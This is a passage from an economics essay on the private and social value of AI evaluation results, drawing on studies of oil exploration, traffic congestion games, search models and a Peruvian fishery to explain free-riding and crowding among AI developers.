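These figures are invented. Esposito and Zhang assume that the share producers capture is below 1, but do not estimate it for real producers, and underinvestment follows almost directly from that assumption. Their model also leaves out private gains that are not part of the value to society. For example, a developer might pay for a benchmark because its own models will look good on it, and could then spend more than the benchmark is worth to everyone else.

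Esposito and Zhang document higher pay for work that requires expert judgement and is hard to reduce to rules, using data on more than a thousand credentialed professionals from micro1, a company that sells expert labour. This supports the claim that difficult questions are expensive to write. However, one company's records may not represent the whole market, and micro1 benefits if buyers believe that experts are scarce. The data do not measure how much of a benchmark's value its producer captures, and the argument about underinvestment depends on that share.

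### Evidence from oil exploration

Oil companies face a similar choice. An exploration well costs millions of dollars, and its result is also evidence about neighbouring areas, where other companies may hold the drilling rights. Each company would therefore like its neighbours to drill first.

Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, studied 2,255 leases in the Gulf of Mexico that the US government sold between 1954 and 1979. A company lost its lease if it had not started exploring within five years. Hendricks and Porter modelled the wait to drill as a war of attrition between two neighbouring leaseholders. Using average revenues and drilling costs, they calculated that each would have about a 5% chance of drilling per quarter, and that there was a 15% chance neither would drill until the last quarter. A single owner of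 both leases would never wait beyond the second quarter.

They then worked out, for each quarter, the share of the remaining leases on which companies began to drill. The share rose at first while companies set up their drilling programmes, fell until the twelfth quarter, rose slowly, and then jumped to a peak in the twentieth and last quarter. Companies never explored 24.3% of the leases, for which they had paid an average of $2.86 million each in 1972 dollars.

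Differences between leases could explain the fall, because companies drill the most promising ones first, but these differences do not easily explain the rise at the end. Oil prices do not easily explain it either, because they were almost constant in real terms for most of the period. Where companies held more than ten leases in the same area from the same year's sales, drilling usually continued into the fifth year, much later than it would have with coordination. Companies may have coordinated in the smallest groups of leases. Successful wells nearby encouraged drilling less than Hendricks and Porter had expected, which fits the theory less well.

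They also considered why the companies didn't agree among themselves on who would drill. Companies interpreted the same geological surveys differently, so they would have struggled to agree on how to share the gains. They may also have feared that explaining their interpretations would lose them an advantage in later auctions. AI developers might hesitate to discuss their evaluation plans for a similar reason, since a plan can reveal what a company expects its next model to do.

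The working paper *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) estimated the size of the loss using records of drilling in the British North Sea from 1964 to 1990. The chances of striking oil in two licence blocks 18 kilometres apart had a correlation of 0.47. Companies could keep their results confidential for about five years, but some results leaked through contractors, shared employees or visible activity at the well.

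Hodgson measured the leakage by comparing how strongly companies reacted to their rivals' wells and to their own. If a company reacts about 64% as strongly to a rival's result as to its own, a natural explanation is that it sees 64% of rivals' results. The full estimate, which allows for distance, timing and earlier wells, was also 64%. It depends on companies treating a result the same way whoever drilled the well.

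Hodgson then simulated what would happen if companies had no reason to wait for one another, because each believed that its rivals would drill no more wells and that the results it had not yet seen would stay secret. Exploration came about a year and a half earlier. Companies drilled only 7.7% more wells but brought about two-thirds more blocks into production. The industry's surplus, meaning oil revenue minus the costs of exploration and production, rose by 52%, from $42.4 billion to $64.5 billion in 2015 dollars. These gains measure the harm from free-riding, but they aren't achievable, since the companies would be wrong about their rivals. The baseline simulation also produced fewer developed blocks than the real North Sea did, so the exact percentages are less certain.

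Secrecy was costly too. When Hodgson let companies see all their rivals' results immediately but kept their drilling habits the same, surplus rose by 24%, because they wasted fewer wells on areas that a rival already knew to be poor. The effect is less clear when companies expect this openness and change their habits. In one simulation, surplus was slightly below the baseline, though the difference could be simulation error. In another, which cut the confidentiality period from five years to zero, surplus rose by 28%. Lengthening the period to seven and a half years also raised surplus, so the actual five-year rule produced less surplus than either of these alternatives.

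Companies explored more where they held a larger share of the surrounding blocks, presumably because they got more of the benefit from what they learned. This suggests that a developer with many related models and products has more reason to pay for an evaluation than a developer with a single model.

### Private reasons for AI developers to test

Evaluations differ from oil wells in ways that mostly make AI developers less willing to wait. A score applies to only one model, so five developers that run the same test on their own models get five different answers. Much of the apparent duplication in the commissioning game is therefore useful work. No one appears to have estimated, as Hodgson did for oil, how closely results for different developers' models are related or how much each developer learns of the others' results.

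The law can also remove the option to wait. A company that signs the EU Code of Practice has to assess its own most advanced models, and it can rely on a competitor's model only under conditions that few will meet. North Sea licences usually required a little exploration, but no such rule made a company drill a particular number of wells to understand its own block. Developers with a legal duty to assess their models can still wait for someone else to invent a better method.

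Reputation gives a developer another reason to test, since customers may avoid a company whose model fails in public. But some of the damage from a serious accident would fall on its competitors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would harm the whole industry's reputation. A developer that prevents such an accident protects its rivals as well and can't charge them for it. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, also argues that developers do too little safety research because it has high fixed costs and considerable spillovers.

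Liability also gives developers a reason to look for dangers beforehand, because they might have to pay for the harm their models cause. Trout argues that market pressure reinforces this incentive for small risks and faulty products, but much less for catastrophes that harm people who are not customers. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so a very large potential loss may count for less in its decisions than it should.

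Lin (2019), in *Do Firms Interact Strategically?*, notes that neighbouring oil companies may impose a negative extraction externality on one another, because if they draw on the same pool, each barrel one extracts leaves one fewer for the other. This gives them a reason to drill early, which works against the incentive to wait for information. AI developers that compete for the same customers have a roughly similar reason to find out early which products their models can support.

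These private incentives fit what developers disclose. About two-thirds of the evaluations in their system cards are internal, so developers evidently pay to test their own models. They have much less reason to pay for new tests or for research into dangers that all models share, because rivals can use that work too. The exception is when they keep some advantage for themselves, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

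## How informed and uninformed developers choose when their choices crowd

The commissioning game left out crowding, which matters for direction results. When developers choose a direction, some may know the evaluation's result while the rest guess, and each developer's profit depends on what the others choose. Traffic researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, because drivers who hear of the same delay tend to crowd onto the same detour. Their models describe drivers, so applying them to AI developers is an inference.

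### Drivers who can pay to know which road is faster

*Risk aversion, the value of information and traffic equilibrium* (De Palma, Lindsey and Picard, 2008) considers drivers choosing between two roads to the same place. The safe route slows down as more drivers use it, but is otherwise the same every day. On a good day, the risky route is faster than the safe one and has room for everyone. On a bad day, for example after an accident, it is slower and gets congested. Drivers know how often bad days happen, but they only learn whether today is one if they pay for a traffic service, which is always right.

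This leaves each driver with three strategies:

- take the safe route every day and pay nothing;
- take the risky route every day and pay nothing;
- pay for the information, then take the risky route on good days and the safe route on bad days.

Drivers differ in their risk aversion, meaning how much extra average travel time they would accept for a more predictable journey. De Palma and colleagues study the equilibrium, where no driver could do better by switching strategies. They find that if the price of information is low enough for anyone to buy it, the buyers are the drivers with middling risk aversion.

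The drivers who mind risk least take the risky route every day. The service would change their route only on bad days, so they would be paying to avoid delays that don't bother them much. The most risk-averse drivers take the safe route every day. The service would give them a faster journey on good days, but on bad days they would take the safe route as before and be worse off by the fee, and bad days are the ones they care about most. Drivers in the middle dislike the delays enough to pay to avoid them, but are not so cautious that they would give up the fast journeys.

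The most risk-averse drivers are not the ones who want information most, which De Palma and colleagues admit is counterintuitive. They attribute this partly to their assumptions that every driver has to travel and that the safe route is better than the risky one on the worst days.

A developer choosing between an established product and a new one can similarly stay with the established product, bet on the new one, or commission an evaluation and follow the result. If the traffic model carries over, a developer that one bad year would ruin will stay with what it already sells, and one that could easily absorb a failure will bet on the new product without testing it first. The developers that commission evaluations will fall between these two.

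### Two directions for AI developers

A simpler example, with invented figures, shows how informed and uninformed developers affect one another. Suppose many developers each choose between a new direction, such as bookkeeping agents, and an established one, such as coding assistants. The new direction pays well only if models have a certain capability. There is a 50% chance that they have it, and an evaluation can determine whether they do.

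If a share *x* of the developers follows the new direction, each of them earns 10 − 4*x* if the capability holds and 2 − 4*x* if it does not. The others follow the established direction and earn 6 − 4(1 − *x*) each. Because of crowding, a developer earns 4 less in a direction that everyone follows than in one it has to itself. A share *m* of the developers is informed, and every developer cares only about what it earns on average.

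Informed developers follow the new direction if the capability holds and the established one if it does not. Uninformed developers have to choose without knowing, so some share *y* of them follows the new direction in either case. The total share in the new direction is then *m* + (1 − *m*)*y* if the capability holds and (1 − *m*)*y* if it does not. On average, it is

*a* = *m*/2 + (1 − *m*)*y*

An uninformed developer's expected payoff is 6 − 4*a* from the new direction and 6 − 4(1 − *a*) from the established one. If one payoff were higher, uninformed developers would move to that direction until the two were equal, which happens at *a* = 1/2. Substituting this into the equation gives *y* = 1/2. Uninformed developers therefore split evenly between the two directions and expect a payoff of 4, whatever share of developers is informed.

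If the capability holds, all of the informed developers and half of the uninformed ones are in the new direction, a share of (1 + *m*)/2. Each of them earns

10 − 4 × (1 + *m*)/2 = 8 − 2*m*

If it does not hold, the same share is in the established direction, and each of them earns

6 − 4 × (1 + *m*)/2 = 4 − 2*m*

An informed developer chooses the better direction in both cases, so it expects to earn the average of these two amounts, 6 − 2*m*. The table gives each developer's earnings first if the capability holds and then if it does not.

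| Share informed | Uninformed, new direction | Uninformed, established direction | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 8 or 0 | 4 or 4 | 8 or 4 |
| 50% | 7 or 1 | 5 or 3 | 7 or 3 |
| 90% | 6.2 or 1.8 | 5.8 or 2.2 | 6.2 or 2.2 |

Informed developers lose their advantage as their number grows, because they all choose the same direction at once. Uninformed developers still earn 4 on average. Those in the new direction earn less than before when the capability holds, because the informed developers join them, and more by the same amount when it does not, because the informed developers leave. In the established direction, these effects are reversed and also cancel out.

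The effects cancel because an extra follower leaves the other developers in a direction worse off by the same amount whether or not the capability holds, and because uninformed developers use both directions and don't mind risk. The chance that the capability holds doesn't have to be 50%. If it were 70%, 70% of the uninformed developers would choose the new direction, and they would expect 4.8 however many others were informed.

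### When uninformed developers gain

Crowding may well be worse when the capability fails. Suppose that if the capability holds, the market for bookkeeping agents is so large that developers don't reduce each other's earnings, and each earns 8. If it fails, they compete for a few customers and each earns 4 − 8*x*. On average the new direction still pays 6 − 4*x*, so if nobody is informed, the developers split evenly and expect 4, as before.

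Informed developers now help the uninformed ones. If the capability holds, they move into a market with room for everyone and leave more customers for those in the established direction. If it does not hold, they leave the market where crowding does the most damage. Solving for the equilibrium in the same way gives these expected earnings:

| Share informed | Informed developer | Uninformed developer | Average over all developers |
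|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 6.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 5.75 | 4.50 | 5.13 |
| 75% | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.38 |
| Five-sixths or more | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

Once two-thirds of developers are informed, the uninformed ones all choose the new direction, because they can count on most of their rivals leaving it if the capability fails. Once five-sixths are informed, so many developers leave if the capability fails that the two directions then have the same payoff, and knowing the result no longer gives a developer any advantage.

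In *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games*, Liu, Amin and Schwartz (2016) found the same pattern in a traffic model. Drivers choose between two roads, one of which is normally faster but prone to accidents. After an accident, each extra car on that road causes more delay. Some drivers know whether there has been an accident, and the rest know only how likely one is. When the share of informed drivers is below a threshold, both groups have shorter journeys than if nobody were informed, and the informed drivers gain more. Above the threshold, the two groups do equally well.

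Above a second threshold, informing more drivers no longer reduces the average cost of a journey. This threshold can be lower than the first, and between the two, an uninformed driver would gain from becoming informed but would make drivers as a whole worse off. In the example with developers, this happens when between 75% and 83% of them are informed. If the capability fails, an extra informed developer moves to the established direction and earns more there, but the developers already there lose more than it and the developers it leaves behind gain together. Liu and colleagues point out that an earlier traffic simulation also found the largest saving when only some drivers were informed.

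### When uninformed developers lose

So far, we have assumed that developers care only about their average earnings. In the first of the two examples, however, a developer that always follows the established direction earns a steady 4 when nobody is informed, and either 5 or 3 when half of its rivals are. Its average is the same, but it is worse off if it chose that direction for the steady income. A developer that always follows the new direction faces less risk when half of its rivals are informed, because its earnings go from 8 or 0 to 7 or 1.

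The same thing happens to drivers in the model by De Palma and colleagues. Drivers who buy information switch from the risky route to the safe one on bad days. Uninformed drivers who stay on the risky route gain because it is less crowded on those days. Trips on the safe route take longer on bad days, and the most risk-averse drivers there lose overall, even though that route is emptier on good days.

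A numerical example in the paper shows the size of these effects. There are 10,000 drivers, and one day in five is bad. Without information, about two-thirds of the drivers take the risky route, which takes 20 minutes on good days and 42.3 minutes on bad ones. The rest take the safe route, which takes 27.8 minutes every day. If everyone then gets the information free, they all take the risky route on good days and arrive in 20 minutes. On bad days they divide between the two routes, and both take 32.7 minutes. Drivers who used to take the safe route save more than 5 minutes on average, but their journey on bad days is about 5 minutes longer than before.

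This is a good trade for most drivers, but nearly 10% are so averse to risk that it leaves them worse off. That share rises to almost 30% in a version with more traffic, more frequent bad days and more cautious drivers. If drivers have to pay for the information, those who stay on the safe route gain slightly as a group when it is expensive and few people buy it, but lose when it is cheap.

Uninformed drivers can also lose if the number of travellers isn't fixed. De Palma and colleagues describe an earlier model, by Emmerink and co-authors, in which information removes the uncertainty that had kept some people at home. Informed drivers travel more, and the uninformed can end up with more congestion than before. The same could easily happen in AI. A favourable evaluation might attract companies that would otherwise have stayed out of the industry, as well as moving existing developers into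 a market, and the new companies would leave everyone already there worse off.

### People choosing between two roads

These models assume that everyone has already worked out how the others will behave, but experiments show what happens while people are still learning. *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (Noussair and Qiao, 2025) describes an experiment in which 48 groups of six people in China and the United States chose between two roads. Drivers on the wide road each lost one point for every driver on it, and those on the narrow road lost two. The best split was four drivers on the wide road and two on the narrow one. Everyone then lost four points, and no one could gain by switching.

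Each group played 40 rounds with nobody informed, 40 with three of the six informed, and 40 with everyone informed, in varying order. Informed players learned after each round how many drivers had taken each road. Uninformed players saw only their own earnings, which included a random amount so that they couldn't work out the traffic exactly. The order mattered when the condition with nobody informed came last, so the average costs below come from the first two conditions each group played.

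| Players informed | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 31–40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | 4.56 |
| Three of six | 4.57 | 4.44 |
| All six | 4.72 | 4.34 |

Compared with informing no one, informing everyone made outcomes worse at first and better later. Both differences are statistically significant, but they roughly cancel out over all 40 rounds. Noussair and Qiao's simulations suggest that the fully informed groups started poorly because, when everyone can see that a road was busy, too many people leave it at once and crowd the other one. By the last ten rounds, the number of drivers on each road varied less in these groups than in the groups without information.

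In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, Noussair and Qiao conclude that informing some or all of the players is better in the long run than informing none. The benefit of informing only some is less certain, since it is not statistically significant in the figures above. When three of the six players were informed, they did no better than the uninformed players in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, they paid 4.37 points on average and the uninformed players paid 4.48.

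Information about past traffic doesn't always help. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2008), in *Road traffic congestion and public information*, ran an experiment in which people chose when to set off rather than which road to take. Publishing how many people had left at each time in the past did not affect how well they coordinated.

An evaluation result would be like learning in advance whether the risky road is clear. Players in these experiments learned only where other people had gone, which is more like reading a market report on how many companies entered each line of business last year. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a crowd reacts to shared information than of how evaluation results affect developers' choices. Players also made the same choice 40 times, while a developer may commit to a major product or line of research only about once a year, in a market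 that has changed since the last time. The first ten rounds are thus probably a better guide to how developers behave than the later ones.

### AI agents choosing between two roads

Shared information does more damage when everyone responds to it in the same way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 AI agents, all running on the same small GPT model, a daily choice between two identical roads. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes if everyone used it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. Each agent could see its own recent journeys and that day's broadcast. The researchers tested four broadcasts, each in ten runs of 60 rounds.

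| Daily broadcast | Typical journey |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| That name, plus a warning that many others may switch to it | 95 minutes |

If the agents had tossed coins to choose a road, their journeys would have averaged just under 61 minutes. Without a broadcast, almost all of them changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth between the roads. With the warning, about 96% of them stayed on one road and left the other nearly empty, apparently because most of them expected the others to switch. An agent on the crowded road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but very few did, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

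Warning only some of the agents worked much better than warning all of them. In groups of 20, some agents got the warning and the others got the previous day's travel times. Journeys took 71 minutes when no agent got the warning, 65 when five did, 80 when 15 did and 95 when all 20 did. About 70% of the agents who saw the travel times chose the less crowded road, while nearly all of those who got the warning avoided it. Groups with five warned agents therefore split more evenly between the roads than groups in which all or none were warned.

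People coped better, and the split between the roads stayed close to even in 12 groups of 20 people who received either the travel times or the warning. When Ezaki and colleagues mixed people with agents, the split became less even as the share of agents rose, and people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents moved in the same direction after the warning but didn't all get stuck on one road, and neither did the GPT agents when the researchers turned on the model's reasoning mode.

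AI developers are not copies of one another, and people run them. But if their strategists ask similar models how to respond to the same published benchmark, they may get similar advice, and their choices could become more alike than those of the drivers in the traffic models. This is only a possibility, because no one in this experiment was choosing a business strategy.

### Customers, staff, computing power and research bets

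AI developers can crowd one another by competing for the same customers, as in the example of the bookkeeping agents. They can also compete for people with a particular skill. If an evaluation shows that a training method works well, the few researchers who know the method can ask for higher pay, and every developer that adopts it has to pay more. Developers also compete for computing power. When several decide to train larger models at the same time, they bid up the price of chips and data-centre space until suppliers can add more.

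If five developers pursue the same research idea and the first to succeed takes most of the reward, the other four may get almost nothing for their effort, and other promising ideas may go untested. This kind of crowding is less like traffic, where the tenth car on a road still reaches its destination, just a little later.

There is little direct evidence on how strong these effects are among AI developers. Barnes's remark that AI companies' offers make it hard for METR to hire suggests that skilled staff are scarce, but not that evaluation results lead developers to compete for the same people. None of the traffic research measured how a developer's earnings fall as its rivals make the same choice. To estimate that, a researcher would need to know when each developer learned a result, what it did next, and how its revenue or costs changed as others followed.

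Followers can also help one another. If many developers build agents, customers get used to them and other companies start selling compatible tools. A developer might then earn more with five rivals than with none, at least until the market is full. In that case, the informed developers who enter first would benefit from being followed, and the crowding models would apply only later.

Frontier developers are also far fewer than drivers, which affects how long a developer can stay ahead. In the models, there are so many drivers that no single driver's choice affects the traffic. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and when one enters a market, the others' earnings change noticeably. An informed developer may therefore hold back from a direction it knows is good if entering would hurt the market for its existing products.

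The drivers in the models also choose simultaneously, whereas a developer can often wait to see what its rivals do. Suppose only one developer knows that the bookkeeping capability holds. If its rivals guess this when it starts hiring accountants, its earnings fall from 8 towards 6 as they join it. To delay this, it may hide its plans or act on the result more slowly.

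## Why a result can be worth most when few have it

Any developer choosing between the two directions would pay to be the first to know whether the capability holds. But if they all find out, they may be no better off, or even worse off, than if nobody had run the evaluation. We can call this "the private-information paradox", though the term isn't standard.

When people react to one another, it is generally hard to tell in advance whether information will help them. *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2018) models travellers who subscribe to different traffic services. A better service can have positive, zero or negative value to a traveller, depending on how many people use each service.

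### How the value falls as more developers know

In the first example with two directions, an uninformed developer expects to earn 4 and an informed one expects to earn 6 − 2*m*, where *m* is the share of developers that are informed. The result is therefore worth the difference, 2(1 − *m*), to each developer that has it. The average gain over all developers is *m* times this, or 2*m*(1 − *m*).

| Share informed | Value to each holder | Average gain over all developers |
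|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

The average gain peaks when half the developers are informed. Three-quarters of all developers then choose the better direction and a quarter choose the other, which is the most profitable split for the industry. If more developers learn the result, the better direction gets too crowded. If they all know it, each earns 6 when the capability holds and 2 when it does not, for an average of 4, the same as when nobody knows.

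### Selling the result or testing separately

Suppose one evaluator has the result and there are 100 developers. The evaluator could sell a single copy for about $2 million. If it charges $1 million instead, 50 developers buy and it earns $50 million, the most it can make. To reach all 100, it would have to give the result away. At the $1 million price, each buyer earns $5 million and keeps $4 million after paying, the same as a developer that doesn't buy, so the evaluator keeps the whole gain.

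This works only if buyers believe the evaluator will stop at 50 copies. A 51st developer would still pay nearly $1 million, but every extra sale reduces what the earlier buyers earn. Buyers will therefore want a contract that limits the number of copies, and the evaluator will want to stop them from passing the result on.

If nobody sells the result, each developer that wants it has to run the evaluation itself, and more developers will do so until the result is worth only what the evaluation costs. If the evaluation costs $500,000, 75 developers run it. Together they gain $37.5 million and spend $37.5 million running the same evaluation 75 times, so the industry gains nothing overall. It would also gain nothing if the result became public immediately, because no developer would then pay for the evaluation.

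### When everyone ends up worse off

In that example, developers as a group break even when they all know the result. With different payoffs, they can lose. Suppose that the new direction pays the same as before, but the established one pays 6 − 4*y*², where *y* is the share of developers in it. Crowding then lowers the established direction's payoff slowly at first and faster as more developers join.

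If no developer knows the result, 62% choose the established direction and each expects to earn 4.47. If every developer knows it, they all choose the new direction when the capability holds, earning 6 each, and the established one when it does not, earning 2 each. The average is then 4.00, which is less than when nobody knows, but a developer that is the only one to know gains 2.

| Share informed | Uninformed developer | Informed developer | Average over all developers |
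|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.47 | 6.47 | 4.47 |
| 25% | 4.44 | 5.89 | 4.81 |
| 50% | 4.36 | 5.27 | 4.81 |
| 75% | 4.21 | 4.63 | 4.53 |
| All | – | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Developers lose because they all move at once. When 62% of them are in the established direction, each developer there loses only 1.53 to crowding, compared with 2.47 if crowding grew in proportion to their number. They don't get the benefit of this smaller loss if the direction is always either full or empty.

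A developer can't avoid the loss by refusing to buy the result, because uninformed developers lose too. If the result costs 0.42, three-quarters of developers buy it, and everyone is left with 4.21. At any price low enough to attract a buyer, every developer ends up with less than 4.47. They would all do better if they agreed not to look at the result, but this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each could then gain 2 by breaking the agreement.

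Clark and Polborn (2006), in *Information and crowding externalities*, similarly found that more accurate information can make people worse off in a model where they choose between two options and care how many others choose the same one.

The value of a public result depends on how crowding works. In the earlier example where crowding is a problem only if the capability fails, each developer earns 4 when nobody knows the result and 5.33 when everyone does. A public result is therefore worth 1.33 to each developer. This is less than the 2 that a sole holder gains, but the whole industry benefits.

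### Private, free and bought traffic information

De Palma and colleagues model drivers who choose between a safe and a risky route. They prove that every driver gains from being the only one informed about traffic, and that this is worth more to a driver than information that everyone gets free or can buy.

The reason is easiest to see in a version of their example where no driver minds risk. Without information, the risky route takes 50 minutes on a bad day and the safe route takes 26. A driver who alone knows that the day is bad saves 24 minutes by switching. One day in five is bad, so she saves an average of 4.8 minutes a day. If all 10,000 drivers know, so many switch that both routes take 32.7 minutes on a bad day. Each driver on the risky route would then save only 17.3 minutes on a bad day, an average of about 3.5 minutes a day.

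De Palma and colleagues consider drivers who differ in how much they mind risk, and measure the value of information by the extra travel time a driver would accept to get it. Drivers who value it most would each accept 5.88 minutes to be the only one informed, but only 4.26 minutes if everyone got the information free. Averaged over all drivers, including the nearly 10% who lose from it, free information is worth 2.19 minutes.

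Fewer drivers buy the information as its price rises, and nobody buys it once the price is equivalent to 5.88 minutes. The benefit of having it on sale shrinks steadily with price for drivers who don't mind risk much, but for more cautious drivers it first grows and then shrinks. It grows because a higher price discourages others from buying, so fewer cars move to the safe route on bad days. If the price rises too far, hardly anyone is informed and little benefit is left. Some cautious drivers therefore do better when everyone has to pay for the information than when it is free.

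Free information can make drivers worse off as a group. In one of the paper's examples, half of the drivers don't mind risk and the other half are extremely averse to it. When the information is free, the cautious half loses more than the other half gains, so the cautious drivers could pay the others to do without it and still be better off.

Private information can be valuable even if bad days almost never happen. A very cautious driver may take the safe route every day because the faster one carries a small chance of a terrible delay. With a reliable private warning, that driver could take the faster route nearly every day. In the paper's main example, the value of the information to the driver who wants it most approaches 5 minutes as bad days become rarer. A developer that stays out of a profitable market because of a rare but ruinous failure might value a private evaluation for the same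 reason.

### Trading on a result

Private information can be worth more to its holder than to society even without crowding. De Palma and colleagues credit this contrast to Hirshleifer's 1971 article on the private and social value of information, which dealt with speculation.

Suppose a company's shares will rise from $100 to $120 when a favourable evaluation becomes public. A trader who pays $50,000 for the result a day early and buys 10,000 shares makes $200,000 before costs. The sellers miss out on the same $200,000. If knowing a day early doesn't change what anyone builds, the trader and the sellers together are $50,000 worse off, because that money paid only for a transfer of wealth from the sellers to the trader.

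A developer could profit in a similar way. If it learns privately that larger models will work well, it can reserve computing power before the price goes up, saving money at the supplier's expense. But if the early order leads the supplier to build a data centre sooner, there may also be an overall gain.

Public information can also do harm by preventing people from sharing a risk. Suppose two developers are trying different approaches, and exactly one of them will succeed and earn $10 million. If they agree beforehand to split the money, each is certain of $5 million. But if an evaluation reveals the winner before they sign, the winner has no reason to share. Before the evaluation, each developer still expects $5 million on average, but has a 50% chance of getting nothing. Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021) model a whole economy in which public information helps people prepare for shocks but also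 restricts trade in risk. If that trade matters more than the preparation, public information is harmful even when it is free and precise.

### Learning of one more road

In the paradox, a developer knows its options but not which is better. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) shows that drivers can also lose by learning of a road they didn't know existed. The title refers to Braess's discovery that adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey slower.

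In one of their examples, drivers can take a direct road or travel in two stages, with a choice of two roads at each stage. There are two groups of drivers. Both know the direct road, but each group knows only one road at each stage, different from the one the other group knows. At first, every journey takes 2.5 units of time. The larger group then learns of the smaller group's first-stage road and starts using it. This slows the smaller group down, so its drivers move to the direct road, which many of the larger group also use. Every journey now takes 2.75 units, even for the drivers who learned of the extra road.

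Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a group never loses by learning of another road when the routes are separate roads between the same two places, or on some slightly more complicated networks. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) proves the same for ring-shaped networks on which several groups of travellers make different journeys. The informational Braess paradox therefore can't explain the losses in the example with two directions. Those losses come from developers reacting together to the same news.

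An evaluation result could affect AI developers whose projects depend on the same resources. Suppose one group of developers learns that it can build its products with a kind of chip that only a second group had used. The first group's demand raises the price of the chips, so the second group gives up its own product and enters the first group's main market. The added competition could leave the first group worse off than before it learned about the chips.

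The "Online Information Paradox" is that, on some road networks, giving drivers information during the journey makes travel worse for everyone. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* (Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues, 2017) tested this with paid volunteers in a laboratory. The results suggest that information can still make travel costs less volatile. The researchers called for more experiments and for evidence from real roads.

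### Searchers who pool their clues

When several developers look for the same breakthrough, sharing what they know can make it less likely that any of them finds it. Nakajima (2026), in *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, shows this with a model of 16 boxes, one of which contains a prize. Each of eight searchers gets a clue that names the right box 20% of the time, and can open one box. The chance that somebody finds the prize depends on how they use the clues:

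| How the searchers choose | Chance that someone finds the prize | Average number of different boxes opened |
|---|---|---|
| All open the box that the most clues name | 38% | 1 |
| A coordinator ignores the clues and assigns eight different boxes | 50% | 8 |
| They pool the clues, choose independently and split the prize if several find it | 60% | 2.7 |
| Each follows its own clue | 83% | 6.2 |
| They pool the clues and a coordinator assigns the eight likeliest boxes | 86% | 8 |

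The box named by the most clues is right 38% of the time, which makes it a much better guess than any single clue. But if all eight searchers open it, the group has tried only one box. Each searcher who ignores its own clue and opens the most-named box instead either lowers the group's chance of finding the right box or leaves it unchanged. On average, the first searcher to switch lowers that chance from 83% to 79%.

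Searchers who compete for the prize have a reason to avoid one another, but they still crowd around the most likely boxes. If the prize is $8 million and those who find it split it equally, each searcher expects about $830,000 when they all follow their own clues and $600,000 when they pool their clues and compete. Here too, pooling leaves each searcher better informed but worse off. But no searcher knows more than the others, so this comparison does not show what an exclusive result is worth.

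The informational Braess paradox arises because drivers learn of new routes. In Nakajima's model, the searchers know about all the boxes from the start and do worse because of how they turn shared evidence into choices. With a coordinator, the same pooled clues produce the best outcome in the table.

The model comes from one researcher at an investment firm, and its numbers are not estimates for any real industry. The problem disappears when evidence is plentiful, because the most likely box is then almost certainly the right one. It is most relevant to early research, where an evaluation gives only a weak hint about which idea will work.

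Keeping clues private helps less when searchers get them from the same source. If each searcher has a 50% chance of copying one common clue, searchers who follow their own clues find the prize 66% of the time, compared with 83% when no one copies. If the chance of copying is 80%, they do slightly worse than they would by pooling their clues and competing. Nakajima points out that AI agents with the same underlying model or evaluation criteria may make similar recommendations, so eight agents may provide far fewer than eight independent opinions. Developers that all rely on the same public benchmark could have the same problem.

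### Evidence from Peruvian fishing boats

Fishing companies want to know where the fish are, but their boats get in one another's way if they all go there. *The Value of Information in a Congested Fishery* (Englander, Karp and Simon, 2023) studies this problem in Peru's anchoveta fishery, the largest in the world by catch. It uses 246,920 records from 2017 to 2019 of where 806 vessels lowered their nets and how much they caught.

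Englander and colleagues treated satellite measurements that help predict where the fish will be, such as sea temperature and chlorophyll, as public information because every company can see them. They treated the previous day's catches by a company's own vessels as private information, because companies share these among their boats but tend to hide them from rivals.

They estimated that making private information slightly more precise would raise the industry's profits by over 20 times as much as making public information more precise by the same percentage. Both estimates were positive, but the one for public information was small enough that the true effect could be negative. Boats that rely on the same satellite data tend to go to the same place, and all make the same mistake if the data are wrong, while those that rely on their own companies' catches are more likely to spread out.

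The model behind these estimates also shows how better information can first hurt and then help. Let *τ* be the cost of crowding relative to the cost of being far from the fish, and let *δ* be the weight that the best possible estimate of the fish's location would give to public information. If errors in public and private information are unrelated and crowding is costly (*τ* between 0 and 1), more precise public information raises profits only if

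*δ* > (3*τ* − 1) / (*τ*² + *τ*)

and more precise private information raises them only if

*δ* > (2*τ* − 1) / *τ*

If *τ* is below one-third, better private information and better public information always help. If *τ* is 0.4, better private information always helps, but better public information helps only once *δ* is above 0.36. Improving very poor satellite data would therefore lower profits at first and raise them later. If *τ* is 0.6, making private information more precise can also lower profits. They rise until *δ* has fallen to one-third, and then they fall.

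The study supports the claim that common information causes more crowding than separate information does. It doesn't measure what a result is worth to a sole holder, because every company in the model has its own private information. The estimates also rely on the model, since the researchers did not observe what happened when information improved. The government limits the total catch, so better information mainly makes fishing cheaper. A favourable AI evaluation could lead to new products, which would give wider sharing more benefits than it has in this fishery.

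### When sharing a result widely does little harm

The paradox does not apply to a pure hazard result, because each developer gains as much from correcting the problem no matter how many others also correct it. The total gain therefore keeps growing until every developer with the problem knows about it.

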